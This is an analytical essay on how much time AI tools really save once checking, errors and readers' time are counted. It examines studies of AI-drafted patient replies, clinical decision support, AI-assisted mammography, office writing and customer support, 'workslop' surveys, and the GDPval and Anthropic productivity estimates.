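Some record systems now draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors through online portals. The clinician can edit the draft or start from a blank message. Tai-Seale and colleagues' *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* timed reading and replying separately for 10,679 replies by 122 physicians. Median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31 in the group that received the tool first, and from 21 to 22 among physicians without it. Replying took no less time, and the replies became longer.

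A later study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, grouped the replies by how much of the draft was kept. The table gives median times in seconds. The medians of the parts do not add up to the median of the total.

| How the clinician replied | Before writing | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank message | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Kept at least 10% of the draft | 53 | 74 | 153 |
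| Kept less than 10% of the draft | 54 | 100 | 171 |

Clinicians who used the draft wrote for 14 seconds less but took 19 seconds longer to begin, so their total time hardly changed. Those who discarded most of the draft spent time reading it and then wrote the reply anyway. Taken at face value, the medians imply that drafts stop saving time once clinicians discard more than about two in nine of them. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the differences in total time could be due to chance and the clinicians chose which drafts to use.

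The wider literature looks similar. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In trials with real patients, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Physicians in Tai-Seale and colleagues' study found drafts helpful as a starting point and for adding empathy, which may explain some of that relief.

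Neither timing study shows how many errors reached patients. Researchers can measure how closely the sent message matches the draft, but a clinician may send a draft unchanged because it is correct or because they didn't read it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that in one test, eye specialists judged between 54% and 90% of GPT-4's replies to patients appropriate, depending on the subspecialty. Most of the others contained unsuitable recommendations, or wrong or missing information. Newer models probably do better, but patients can still be harmed by following wrong advice that a clinician failed to catch.

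### Help with diagnosis and treatment

Doctors who ask an AI for a diagnosis may not benefit even when its answer is better than their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and those without it took 565. That difference could be due to chance.

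Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one unaided, so physicians can't easily tell when to accept the AI's answer. The trial did not test this explanation. Other possible explanations are that the physicians wrote poor requests or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

A second trial tested decisions about what to do next for a patient, such as which tests to order and how to treat. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians five cases based on real patients, revealing the information in stages. Half could use GPT-4 alongside the usual reference sources. The GPT-4 group scored 43.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 35.7 for the others, a gain of 6.5 points after statistical adjustment. They took about two minutes longer per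 case, roughly 13 minutes instead of 11.5.

The extra time explains little of this gain. Physicians who spent a minute longer on a case scored 0.6 points higher on average, so two extra minutes would account for about 1.2 of the 6.5 points. The gain was 5.4 points after adjusting for time spent. It was 3.7 points after adjusting for the length of the answers, so part of the gain may come from writing more.

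The scoring did not penalise wrong answers, which favours a tool that suggests many options. Goh and colleagues therefore also had the responses rated for potential harm. The share with a high likelihood of harm was 4.2% with GPT-4 and 2.9% without it, while the share with a medium likelihood was 8.5% with GPT-4 and 11.4% without it. Overall, the researchers found little or no difference.

The tool made these physicians slower but improved their answers, so whether it is worth using depends on whether the better answers justify the extra time. In the trial, it added two minutes per case, but the 6.5-point gain on a scoring sheet can't be converted into errors prevented or patients who recover.

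Trials in working clinics have begun to measure what happens to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of the country's primary care. Half used a record system in which an AI model reviewed their entries and raised a red alert when it classified something as wrong or harmful. The AI therefore checked the clinician's work, whereas usually the clinician checks the AI's.

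This added no noticeable time. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the computing cost 4 cents per patient. Reviewers rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. AI may therefore have a modest benefit, but the trial does not establish one.

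An expert panel examined 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed only 195 of the alerts in full and ignored 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, so in most of those the clinician must not have followed the advice fully. Estimates of AI's drawbacks usually focus on overtrust, but the problem here was mostly that clinicians trusted the advice too little.

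Better clinical notes can make care look better than it is. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics in Nigeria write a care plan and then revise it after feedback from an AI model. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans. Physicians on site, who examined the same patients without knowing which plan was which, saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results were mixed, with fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative.

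### One reader or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial of about 106,000 women used AI to decide which scans needed a second reader, as Meta does with code changes. Software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists saw only after reading the scan without them.

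*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports interim results for the first 80,000 women. The table covers women in the AI group whose scans received a score.

| AI risk score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 |

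The software failed to score another 306 scans, which two radiologists read as usual. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in total in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. Skipping the second reader on 36,815 scans accounts for nearly all of the difference. The trial's design reduced checking, and nobody had to read faster or decide scan by scan how much checking to do.

Lång and colleagues also planned to use the prevalence effect. They expected radiologists who knew a scan's score to suspect cancer more readily in high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones.

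*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. AI-supported reading found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% with two readers and no AI. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. The closest thing to escaped errors is the cancers that surface between screening rounds. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That gap could be chance, but the result was enough to show that cutting the second reader had not appreciably raised the rate.

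The 44% reduction is in the number of readings, not the time spent, because the trial did not time the radiologists. Assuming 50 scans an hour, Lång and colleagues estimated that the AI group's scans would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months less to read. The time per scan may well have differed between the groups, since a radiologist reading alone might be more careful and the AI's marks take time to inspect. Still, readings in the AI group would have had to take 80% longer on average than in the control group to cancel the saving.

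The trial ran at one reading centre with one AI system, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. A clinic with less experienced readers can't assume the same result with a single reader.

### When the AI is wrong

Results look much worse in experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions. Sánchez describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

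Radiologists can also miss cancers because the AI missed them. In an eye-tracking study of ten British screening readers, also described by Sánchez, the median reader caught 71% of the cancers the software had overlooked when reading without it, but 39% when reading with it.

Both experiments contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening does, and no patient's health depended on the answers. They show that the danger of over-reliance exists, and the Swedish trial shows that it need not outweigh the benefit. Its radiologists must sometimes have followed a misleading score, and any cancers they missed as a result count against the AI group in Gommers and colleagues' figures. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could still grow as radiologists get used to the software.

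The danger is probably greater with diagnoses than with marks on an image, because a diagnosis is harder to check. Sánchez cites a trial of 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received AI suggestions with planted errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose suggestions had none. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial shows that training doesn't remove the effect, but not whether training reduces it. In another experiment, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' performance about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

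### Notes and mammograms compared

Nabla's 23 seconds per note comes to about 38 minutes per 100 notes. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 mammogram readings for 53,043 women with AI and 109,692 for 52,872 women without it. That is 0.92 fewer readings per woman with AI, which saves about 110 minutes per 100 women at 50 readings an hour.

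| | Visit notes with Nabla | Mammograms with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved per 100 patients | 38 minutes, from logs | 110 minutes, from an assumed reading speed |
| Effect on errors | Not counted | 1.4 more cancers found per 1,000 women, no more false alarms |
| Break-even error cost | 38 minutes, if one more note in 100 contains an error | None needed |

On these measures the mammography software is both faster and better, but there is too little evidence to judge the scribe. If the scribe's signed notes contain one more error per 100 than notes written by hand, it saves time only when each extra error takes less than 38 minutes to deal with. If they contain three more, the limit is 13 minutes. Correcting a wrong dose while the patient is still in the room takes one minute, but the same mistake can take hours to deal with if another doctor prescribes from it. The scribe might instead reduce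 errors, since doctors who write up their notes in the evening forget things.

The missing number is therefore the change in errors left in signed notes. Lukac and colleagues asked physicians how often they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies, and the average answer was close to "occasionally". This leaves out errors that nobody noticed and doesn't cover notes written by hand. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* used a more promising method at a Melbourne hospital, collecting the transcript, the uncorrected AI note and the final note for each visit. Comparing the three can show which errors clinicians fixed and which they left in the signed note. A trial could also check the notes from visits without a scribe against transcripts if it recorded those visits too.

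None of these trials measured the time other clinicians lose to a wrong note, or the time patients spend reading longer messages and acting on bad advice. The Swedish trial did not settle the cost of treating cancers that would never have caused harm. AI-supported reading found 68 cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, against 45 without it, and some of these might have stayed harmless for life. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of these cancers, which is mildly reassuring. The costs of the software and of monitoring it also have to be subtracted from the saving.

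None of them has followed clinicians long enough to see what happens to their own skills, either. Sánchez cites a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland who began using AI to spot adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study covered only the three months before and after the introduction and had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. If the loss of skill is real, later trials will compare AI with weaker unaided clinicians and overstate how much it helps.

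## Working the estimate for writing and office work

Most office writing matters less than a court filing or a prescription, and few rules specify who has to check it. A wrong figure in a memo can reach several people before anyone notices it. An estimate for office work therefore depends on whether it includes only the writer's work or also the work of the document's readers. The studies with the clearest gains include only the writer's.

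### Two experiments with clear gains

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals in early 2023, including marketers, consultants and managers. Each person did two short writing tasks typical of their job, such as a press release, a brief report or a delicate email. Half of them could use ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, on the second task. People without it took 27 minutes on average, and those with it took 11 minutes (40%) less. Experienced professionals from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT, and gave the ChatGPT group grades 18% higher.

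A fifth of the people with access didn't use the tool, and some of the control group used it anyway, so the effect on actual users was probably larger.

The times include the little checking that participants did. A third of the people with access to ChatGPT said they submitted its first answer unchanged. Another 53% said they edited it, but on average they worked on the text for 3.3 minutes after pasting it in. Those who spent longer did not get better grades. Participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher than its raw output graded on its own.

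The graders judged the writing, content and originality but did not check facts. The tasks did not call for precise facts, and Noy and Zhang expected that checking every claim in an open-ended research task would exceed their budget. Since the participants earned bonuses for good grades, they had no reason to check facts either. Noy and Zhang expect the need for fact-checking to reduce the savings in real jobs.

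The tool saved 11 minutes per task, so it would save no time if checking the draft took the writer 11 extra minutes or more. A marketer can check a press release against what they already know about the product in two or three minutes. Checking 30 unfamiliar figures in a market report would take 15 minutes at half a minute each, which is more than the tool saved.

Customer support is another kind of work where checking takes little time. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large software company. An AI tool, introduced mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, suggested replies for agents to send, edit or ignore. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour, or about 13% less time per issue. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%. A version revised in November 2023 reported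 gains of 14% on average and 34% for novices.

Agents read the suggestions during the chat, so the hourly figure includes that reading. The suggestions were short and about one company's products, and the tool offered none where it had too little training data. Customers also did part of the checking by trying the fix and reporting back within minutes. The share of chats resolved successfully rose slightly, so the agents did not gain speed by giving worse answers overall. These measures would still not detect wrong advice that left a customer satisfied.

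For the best agents, the speed gain was small and quality fell slightly, yet they followed the suggestions more often over time. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a later field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in which the weakest fifth of customer-service agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time and the strongest fifth 18%. A skilled agent who already knows the answer gains little from a suggestion but still has to read it before rejecting it.

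### Office assistants in ordinary use

Real jobs mix many kinds of task, and workers have to find out for themselves where a tool helps. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-month trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of them, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting programs. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, but they used computer records instead of asking workers how much time they had saved.

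Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Those who used it in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours, a 31% reduction. There was some evidence that they also finished documents 5% to 25% faster. Time in meetings did not change, although workers used Copilot most often to summarise meetings.

The email saving depends on the definition of email time. An earlier analysis of the experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), covered about 6,000 workers at 56 firms and measured the time they spent reading emails. Workers with access to Copilot saved 12 minutes a week, less than a sixth of the 1.3 hours.

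Dillon and colleagues counted sessions instead. A session starts when someone opens an email and continues until they have gone 15 minutes without opening another. By this measure, someone who opens one short email every ten minutes all morning spends the whole morning on email. If they deal with the same messages in a single half-hour block, their recorded time falls by hours. Regular Copilot users did group their email into blocks, which gave them about four more hours of uninterrupted time a week. That is a benefit, but it shouldn't be counted as four hours of work that the tool did for them.

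The number of documents the workers wrote rose only slightly, and the rise could be chance, so it isn't clear that they spent the time writing more. The records don't cover the content of the work, and they can't show whether a summary left out a deadline or how long a colleague spent sorting out the result. Dillon and colleagues also cite a Danish study in which AI chatbots had no measurable effect on workers' hours or earnings.

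### Workslop

Researchers at BetterUp Labs, part of a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab coined "workslop" for AI-generated content that looks like good work but does too little to advance the task. *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Harvard Business Review, 2025) reports their survey of 1,150 full-time US employees. About 40% had received workslop in the past month, and those who had ever encountered it estimated that it made up 15.4% of the content they received at work. Each instance took an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with. Using the respondents' salaries, the researchers put the cost at $186 a month.

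BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* describes the $186 a month as a cost per employee, but it applies only to people who receive workslop. The researchers' estimate that a company of 10,000 loses over $9 million a year assumes that 41% of the staff, or 4,100 people, each lose that amount. Spread over all 10,000 employees, the cost is about $76 a month each.

Neither figure subtracts the time the sender saved. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, which covers 1,004 respondents, reports that each instance took the recipient 1 hour and 51 minutes. The sender would have needed about 20 minutes less, or about 91 minutes, to do the work themselves. If the sender spent 10 minutes with the AI tool, they saved 81 minutes while the recipient lost 111. The company's net loss was then 30 minutes, roughly a quarter of the time counted in the $9 million figure.

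The wording of the survey question also affects the results. *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) quotes the question in full. It asked about work that respondents believed was AI-generated and that was unhelpful, low quality or seemed to show too little effort. It added that such work might have been too long, hard to read, "fancy", or different in tone from usual. A respondent could therefore count a colleague's clumsy memo written without AI, and would miss a poor AI memo that read naturally.

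Collins has two larger objections. The survey did not ask how much time people lose to bad work written without AI, so it can't show how much of the burden AI added. It also did not ask about helpful AI-generated work, so someone who received nine good AI-written documents and one bad one would be counted only as having received workslop. About 10% of respondents said that receiving workslop made the sender seem more capable or trustworthy, which suggests that some people weren't reading the questions carefully.

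The figures don't fit together well either. *Workslop*, a preprint based on a survey of 962 US desk workers, found that recipients lost about 3.4 hours a month, which is fewer than two instances at nearly two hours each. If those made up 15.4% of what recipients got from colleagues, they would have received only about 11 pieces of work that month, and most office workers receive far more. Most likely, people described an instance bad enough to remember, and the typical one took much less time.

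The survey is better evidence that the problem is common than of what it costs. In Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock's 2026 preprint, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, 53% of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. People have little reason to invent that about themselves. The main reason they gave for sending it was having too much to do. Sending workslop was also more common among respondents who trusted AI a lot and those whose employers encouraged its use. Over-trust may therefore explain part of the problem, though a survey can't establish causation.

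### Debts that somebody else repays

*AI Debt* treats workslop as one case of a wider pattern in which judges, teachers, reviewers, managers, clients and colleagues have to check, correct or reject work that its producer did not check properly. The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for the later work that shortcuts in code create. The paper defines AI debt as the accumulated obligation to fix AI-generated work that people produced faster than they validated it.

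In office work, the principal of the debt can be treated as the skipped checking and repair, and the interest as the extra work caused by finding an error late. A wrong sales figure takes a minute to correct in a draft. After a manager has copied it into a budget, somebody has to correct the budget too, and explain the change to everyone who used it. The debtor is the person who skipped the check, but somebody else often has to do the later work, and a person who never has to do that work has no reason to skip fewer checks.

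The paper's proposals aim to return the debt of unchecked work to the people who created it. They include rules on what counts as finished work, reviews that a document must pass before it goes out, and rights for the people who receive it, such as the right to return an unchecked report without repairing it. The paper builds a framework from existing evidence and does not measure the size of the debt.

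Clients bear this burden too. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) describe in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* how Deloitte Australia apologised after a A$440,000 report for the federal government turned out to contain several AI-generated errors. In their own international research, 66% of employees who used AI at work had at some point relied on its output without evaluating it, though this figure doesn't show how often they did so or whether the work mattered.

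### Surveys of time spent checking

Much of the widely quoted evidence on how much saved time goes into checking and rework comes from software companies. News reports attribute a figure of 40% to Workday, but its report *Beyond Productivity* gives 37%, based on a survey of 3,200 people in November 2025. Respondents estimated how many hours a week AI saved them, and how many they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output "received from others". Workday took the midpoint of each range people chose, added up the answers to each question, and divided the total hours of rework by the total hours saved.

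The 37% therefore measures checking and repair passed on to colleagues, which most estimates leave out. It doesn't cover the time people spend checking their own drafts. In Workday's *The Productivity Paradox*, however, an executive explains the loss by saying that the most frequent users spend the most time verifying their own AI results. A company that believed this might train its heaviest users to write better requests, although the 37% reflects problems in the work their colleagues send them.

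Workday also reports that only 14% of employees consistently get a net benefit from AI. That is hard to reconcile with a loss of 37% of the time saved, since employees would still keep an average of more than six hours out of every ten. Both figures can be right only if a few people get most of the gain, or if Workday defines "consistently" strictly.

Other companies' surveys give very different answers. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* collects several of them:

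| Company | What it sells | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sage | Accounting software | 48% of finance staff spend 15 or more hours a week on verification, and 19% more than 30 |
| Foxit | Document software | Ordinary users save 3.6 hours a week and spend 3 hours 50 minutes reviewing AI output |
| Insightsoftware | Accounting software | Most save 1 to 5 hours a week; 20% often have extra work checking |
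| Workday | Personnel and finance software | 37% of saved time goes into rework |

If Sage's respondents counted only time spent checking AI output, nearly a fifth of finance staff would be spending three-quarters of a 40-hour week on it. The figure is easier to believe if they also counted the checking of accounts that finance staff have always done, but then we can learn little about AI from it.

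Foxit's figures imply a loss of 14 minutes a week for ordinary AI users only if those users reported their time savings before subtracting the time they spent checking. In the one-page brief example, the work took 90 minutes by hand and 34 with AI, including 26 minutes of checking and 4 of repair. An analyst asked how much time the tool saved would probably answer 56 minutes. Subtracting the 30 minutes of checking and repair from that answer would count them twice and leave a saving of only 26 minutes. A survey can avoid this by asking people how long their last job with AI took from start to finish, and how long a similar one took by hand.

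Companies that sell a remedy also have a reason to publish evidence of the problem. Sage recommends AI whose reasoning people can trace. Zapier sells tools for connecting and automating software, and it found that people with such tools reported the strongest gains, according to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week*. This doesn't make the results false, and several surveys agree that checking takes up a noticeable share of the time saved. But all of them rely on people's recall, which proved badly wrong in METR's trial.

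Direct measurements are rare, and the screen recordings from METR's trial covered only software developers. For office documents, a researcher would have to record how long both the writer and the readers spend on each one.

### One report, five readers

Suppose that an AI tool saves the writer of a report an hour, and that five colleagues have to read it. The group gains as long as the extra time per reader stays below:

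break-even time per reader = writer's time saved ÷ number of readers

With five readers, this is 12 minutes. The table shows how quickly it falls as the number of readers grows, and how much additional text would take that long to read at 240 words a minute.

| Readers | Break-even time per reader | Equivalent in extra words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 14,400 |
| 5 | 12 minutes | 2,880 |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 1,440 |
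| 30 | 2 minutes | 480 |

A padded report will rarely waste more of five readers' time than it saved the writer, because few reports contain 2,880 unnecessary words. With 30 readers, one extra page is enough to cancel the saving. If the readers' time is worth twice as much as the writer's, the break-even for five readers halves to six minutes each.

Readers lose much more time when they have to work out what a report means or whether it is right. The workslop survey puts the loss at 116 minutes per instance, so five readers who each work through a bad report alone lose 580 minutes. The hour saved on every report would then cover the losses only if fewer than about one report in ten were that bad. If one reader sorts out the problem and tells the other four before they start, the limit rises to about one in two. The 116 minutes probably describes unusually bad cases, so the true limits are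 likely to be higher.

Checking usually takes less time overall when the writer does it. Suppose that two figures in the report contradict each other and each of the five readers spends 15 minutes finding out which is correct. The readers lose 75 minutes, so the group is 15 minutes worse off than if the writer had worked by hand. If the writer instead spends 20 minutes checking the draft and corrects the figure, the writer's saving falls from 60 minutes to 40, but the readers lose no time and the group gains 40 minutes. With five readers, a minute of the writer's checking saves the group time if it saves each reader more than 12 seconds.

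A manager who looked only at the writer's time would prefer the unchecked report, which appears to save 20 minutes more. Timing the readers could also show a benefit, because Noy and Zhang's graders thought the AI-assisted texts were better written, and a clearer report may take less time to read.

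## From single tasks to firms and the economy

Economists estimate AI's productivity gains for a whole country by adding up the savings on thousands of tasks. Each saving depends on an assumption about how long checking takes, and counting a few more minutes of checking per task can halve the total.

### Adding up the tasks

The usual method relies on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in the 1970s. Under this theorem, when a task becomes cheaper, the economy gains roughly in proportion to what it spends on that task. If bookkeeping accounts for 2% of all costs and takes 10% less work, the economy becomes about 0.2% more productive. A tool that makes a rare task a hundred times faster hardly changes overall productivity.

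Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applies the theorem to the savings of about 80% that Claude estimated from chat logs. For each occupation, Claude also estimated how workers divide their time between tasks. Anthropic multiplied each task's share of working time by the occupation's share of the US wage bill, then by the gain from AI, and added up the results. It assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the logs.

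The method measures each gain as the natural logarithm of the speedup. Cutting a task's time by 80% makes it five times faster, and the logarithm of 5 is 1.61. If an occupation earns 2% of all wages and spends a quarter of its time on such a task, it contributes 0.02 × 0.25 × 1.61, or 0.8%. Spread over ten years, that adds 0.08 percentage points to annual growth.

Anthropic's total was 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year, or 18% over the decade. If AI made every affected task five times faster, those tasks would have to make up about 11% of the wage bill to produce that gain. Software developers contributed 19% of the gain, while restaurants, construction and retail contributed little. The calculation assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that the models never improve, so Anthropic does not present it as a forecast.

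Checking can affect this sum in several places. When users check the output, the checking adds to the time the task takes with AI. When a colleague checks it, the time is added to another task, often in another occupation, and the method treats that task as unchanged. An error that nobody catches makes somebody else's work less valuable, and the method leaves out that loss too.

### GDPval's hundredfold speedup

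GDPval is OpenAI's test of AI models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and other experts compared the models' results with a professional's without knowing which was which. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks about 100 times faster than experts, a figure repeated in Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). According to the passage of the announcement quoted in Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark*, the figure covers only "pure model inference time" and leaves out human oversight.

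The paper behind the announcement estimates what happens when an expert reviews every draft. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used 220 of the tasks, which took experts an average of 404 minutes by hand. Reviewing a draft took 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes to write one, and graders preferred its work to the professional's 39% of the time. The calculation assumes that the expert uses those drafts and redoes the other 61% of tasks from scratch:

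4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

This is 1.12 times faster than working by hand. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the average time is 113.5 ÷ 0.39, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times faster.

| Model | Drafts preferred to the professional's work | Speedup, model time only | Speedup with review, one draft | Speedup with review, repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
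| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

An expert who used the weakest model and reviewed its work would take longer than one working alone, even though that model looks the fastest when only its running time is counted. If review takes 109 minutes, asking for a single draft saves time only if the expert can use more than about 28% of drafts.

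The 1.39 figure depends on every task having the same chance of success. Suppose instead that GPT-5 succeeds 78% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, for the same 39% average. An expert who gives up after two failed drafts would then take about 395 minutes on average and save almost no time. The 1.12 figure may also be slightly too high, because models did worse on longer tasks, which take the most time to redo.

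In other ways the calculation understates the model's usefulness. It counts as failures both drafts that graders judged equal to the professional's work and drafts that were slightly worse but usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 drafts that lost, and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts redid only the drafts with those ratings, they would redo at most 18% of tasks, and the speedup would be about 2.2.

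About 3% of the losing drafts, and so at most 1.8% of all drafts, contained catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every one. If half of them got through, and professionals never made such mistakes, the 44 minutes saved per task would be worthwhile only if each mistake that got through did less harm than losing about 80 hours of work.

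Lijo works out the range without assuming how much repair a rejected draft needs. If every rejected draft has to be redone in full, the speedup is 1.12. If none needs any repair, the expert still spends 4.5 minutes waiting and 109 reviewing:

404 ÷ (4.5 + 109) = 3.56

This is the speedup ceiling for GDPval's own way of working. A model that answered instantly would raise it only to 3.7.

The 109 minutes are uncertain because they come from graders who were ranking pieces of work. Graders had to read the instructions and source files for the first time, while the person responsible for a task would already have read them. But deciding which of two reports is better takes less care than making sure one is fit to send. The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to specify the task, because the experts had already written full instructions. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues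 cut those instructions to 42% of their length. If writing proper instructions took 20 minutes, the ceiling would fall to about 3.

### What newer models change

Scores have risen a lot since then. Epoch AI explains that the public leaderboard reports both the share of wins and the share of wins plus ties. Using wins plus ties, the best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. The best model on Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 poster on *GDPval* scored about 74%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for that model and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. In the conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues kept the old table of speedups without adding newer models.

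The same formula gives a rough update. The table treats ties as usable and keeps GPT-5's drafting time and the 109-minute review.

| Case | Drafts redone | Total time | Speedup | Share of time spent reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.4% | 325 minutes | 1.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.1% | 175 minutes | 2.3 | 62% |
| A model that never fails | 0% | 114 minutes | 3.6 | 96% |
| GPT-5.5, with review time halved | 15.1% | 120 minutes | 3.4 | 45% |

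An expert using GPT-5.5 would gain almost as much from halving the review time as from a model that never failed. Newer models have probably moved closer to the limit that review time puts on gains. To exceed that limit, experts would have to review drafts faster, or skip reviewing some once audits had shown that errors were rare enough.

### Anthropic's correction for failures

Anthropic's first estimate included some checking time. When Claude estimated how long a person had spent on a task, its instructions were to include time spent reading and reviewing the output. But Claude was guessing from a transcript, which didn't show what people did after they closed the chat. The estimated time savings were about 95% for compiling information from reports and only 20% for checking diagnostic images. Someone who compiles figures with AI may then have to compare them with the reports, and the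 transcript wouldn't include that time.

The company revised the estimate in January. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, acknowledge that the gains will be smaller than the speedups suggest if workers have to check the output. They therefore multiplied the gain on each task by Claude's success rate on it. This cut the estimate from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for conversations in the chat app and to 1.0 for work that businesses send to Claude through its programming interface.

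This adjustment corrects for failures but not for checking. Appel and colleagues say it fits a worker who uses AI only on the parts of a task where it works and does the rest by hand. Such a worker would never waste time on bad drafts or need to check good ones. In practice, people usually have to check a draft to know whether it is good.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 12 in the chat, and Claude succeeds 66% of the time, as it did on college-level conversations. Suppose the worker then spends 10 minutes checking each result outside the chat, and does the task by hand if the result is wrong. The last column scales Anthropic's 1.8 points by the gain in each row.

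| What the estimate counts | Average gain (logarithm) | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds, with no checking outside the chat | 1.61 | 1.8 points |
| Failures count as no gain | 1.06 | 1.2 points |
| Checking the successes also takes 10 minutes each | 0.66 | 0.7 points |
| Failures also cost the 22 minutes spent on them | 0.56 | 0.6 points |

In this example, checking reduces the estimate by as much as the failures did. The effect is large because the original speedup is large. Ten extra minutes nearly double the length of a 12-minute job, but would add only about a fifth to a 48-minute one. If each check took 3 minutes instead of 10, the final figure would be about 0.9 points.

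Nobody has measured the average checking time for these conversations, and the 10-minute figure is invented. The success rates are uncertain too, because Claude judged its own success from the transcripts. A plausible answer with a wrong figure could count as a success, and the user might find the mistake a week later.

### Tasks that AI doesn't speed up

Appel and colleagues also tested what happens if workers cannot easily replace one task with another. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster must still spend the same hours in the classroom. The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which the original estimate sets to 1 within each occupation. This lets workers shift some effort towards the tasks that AI has made faster.

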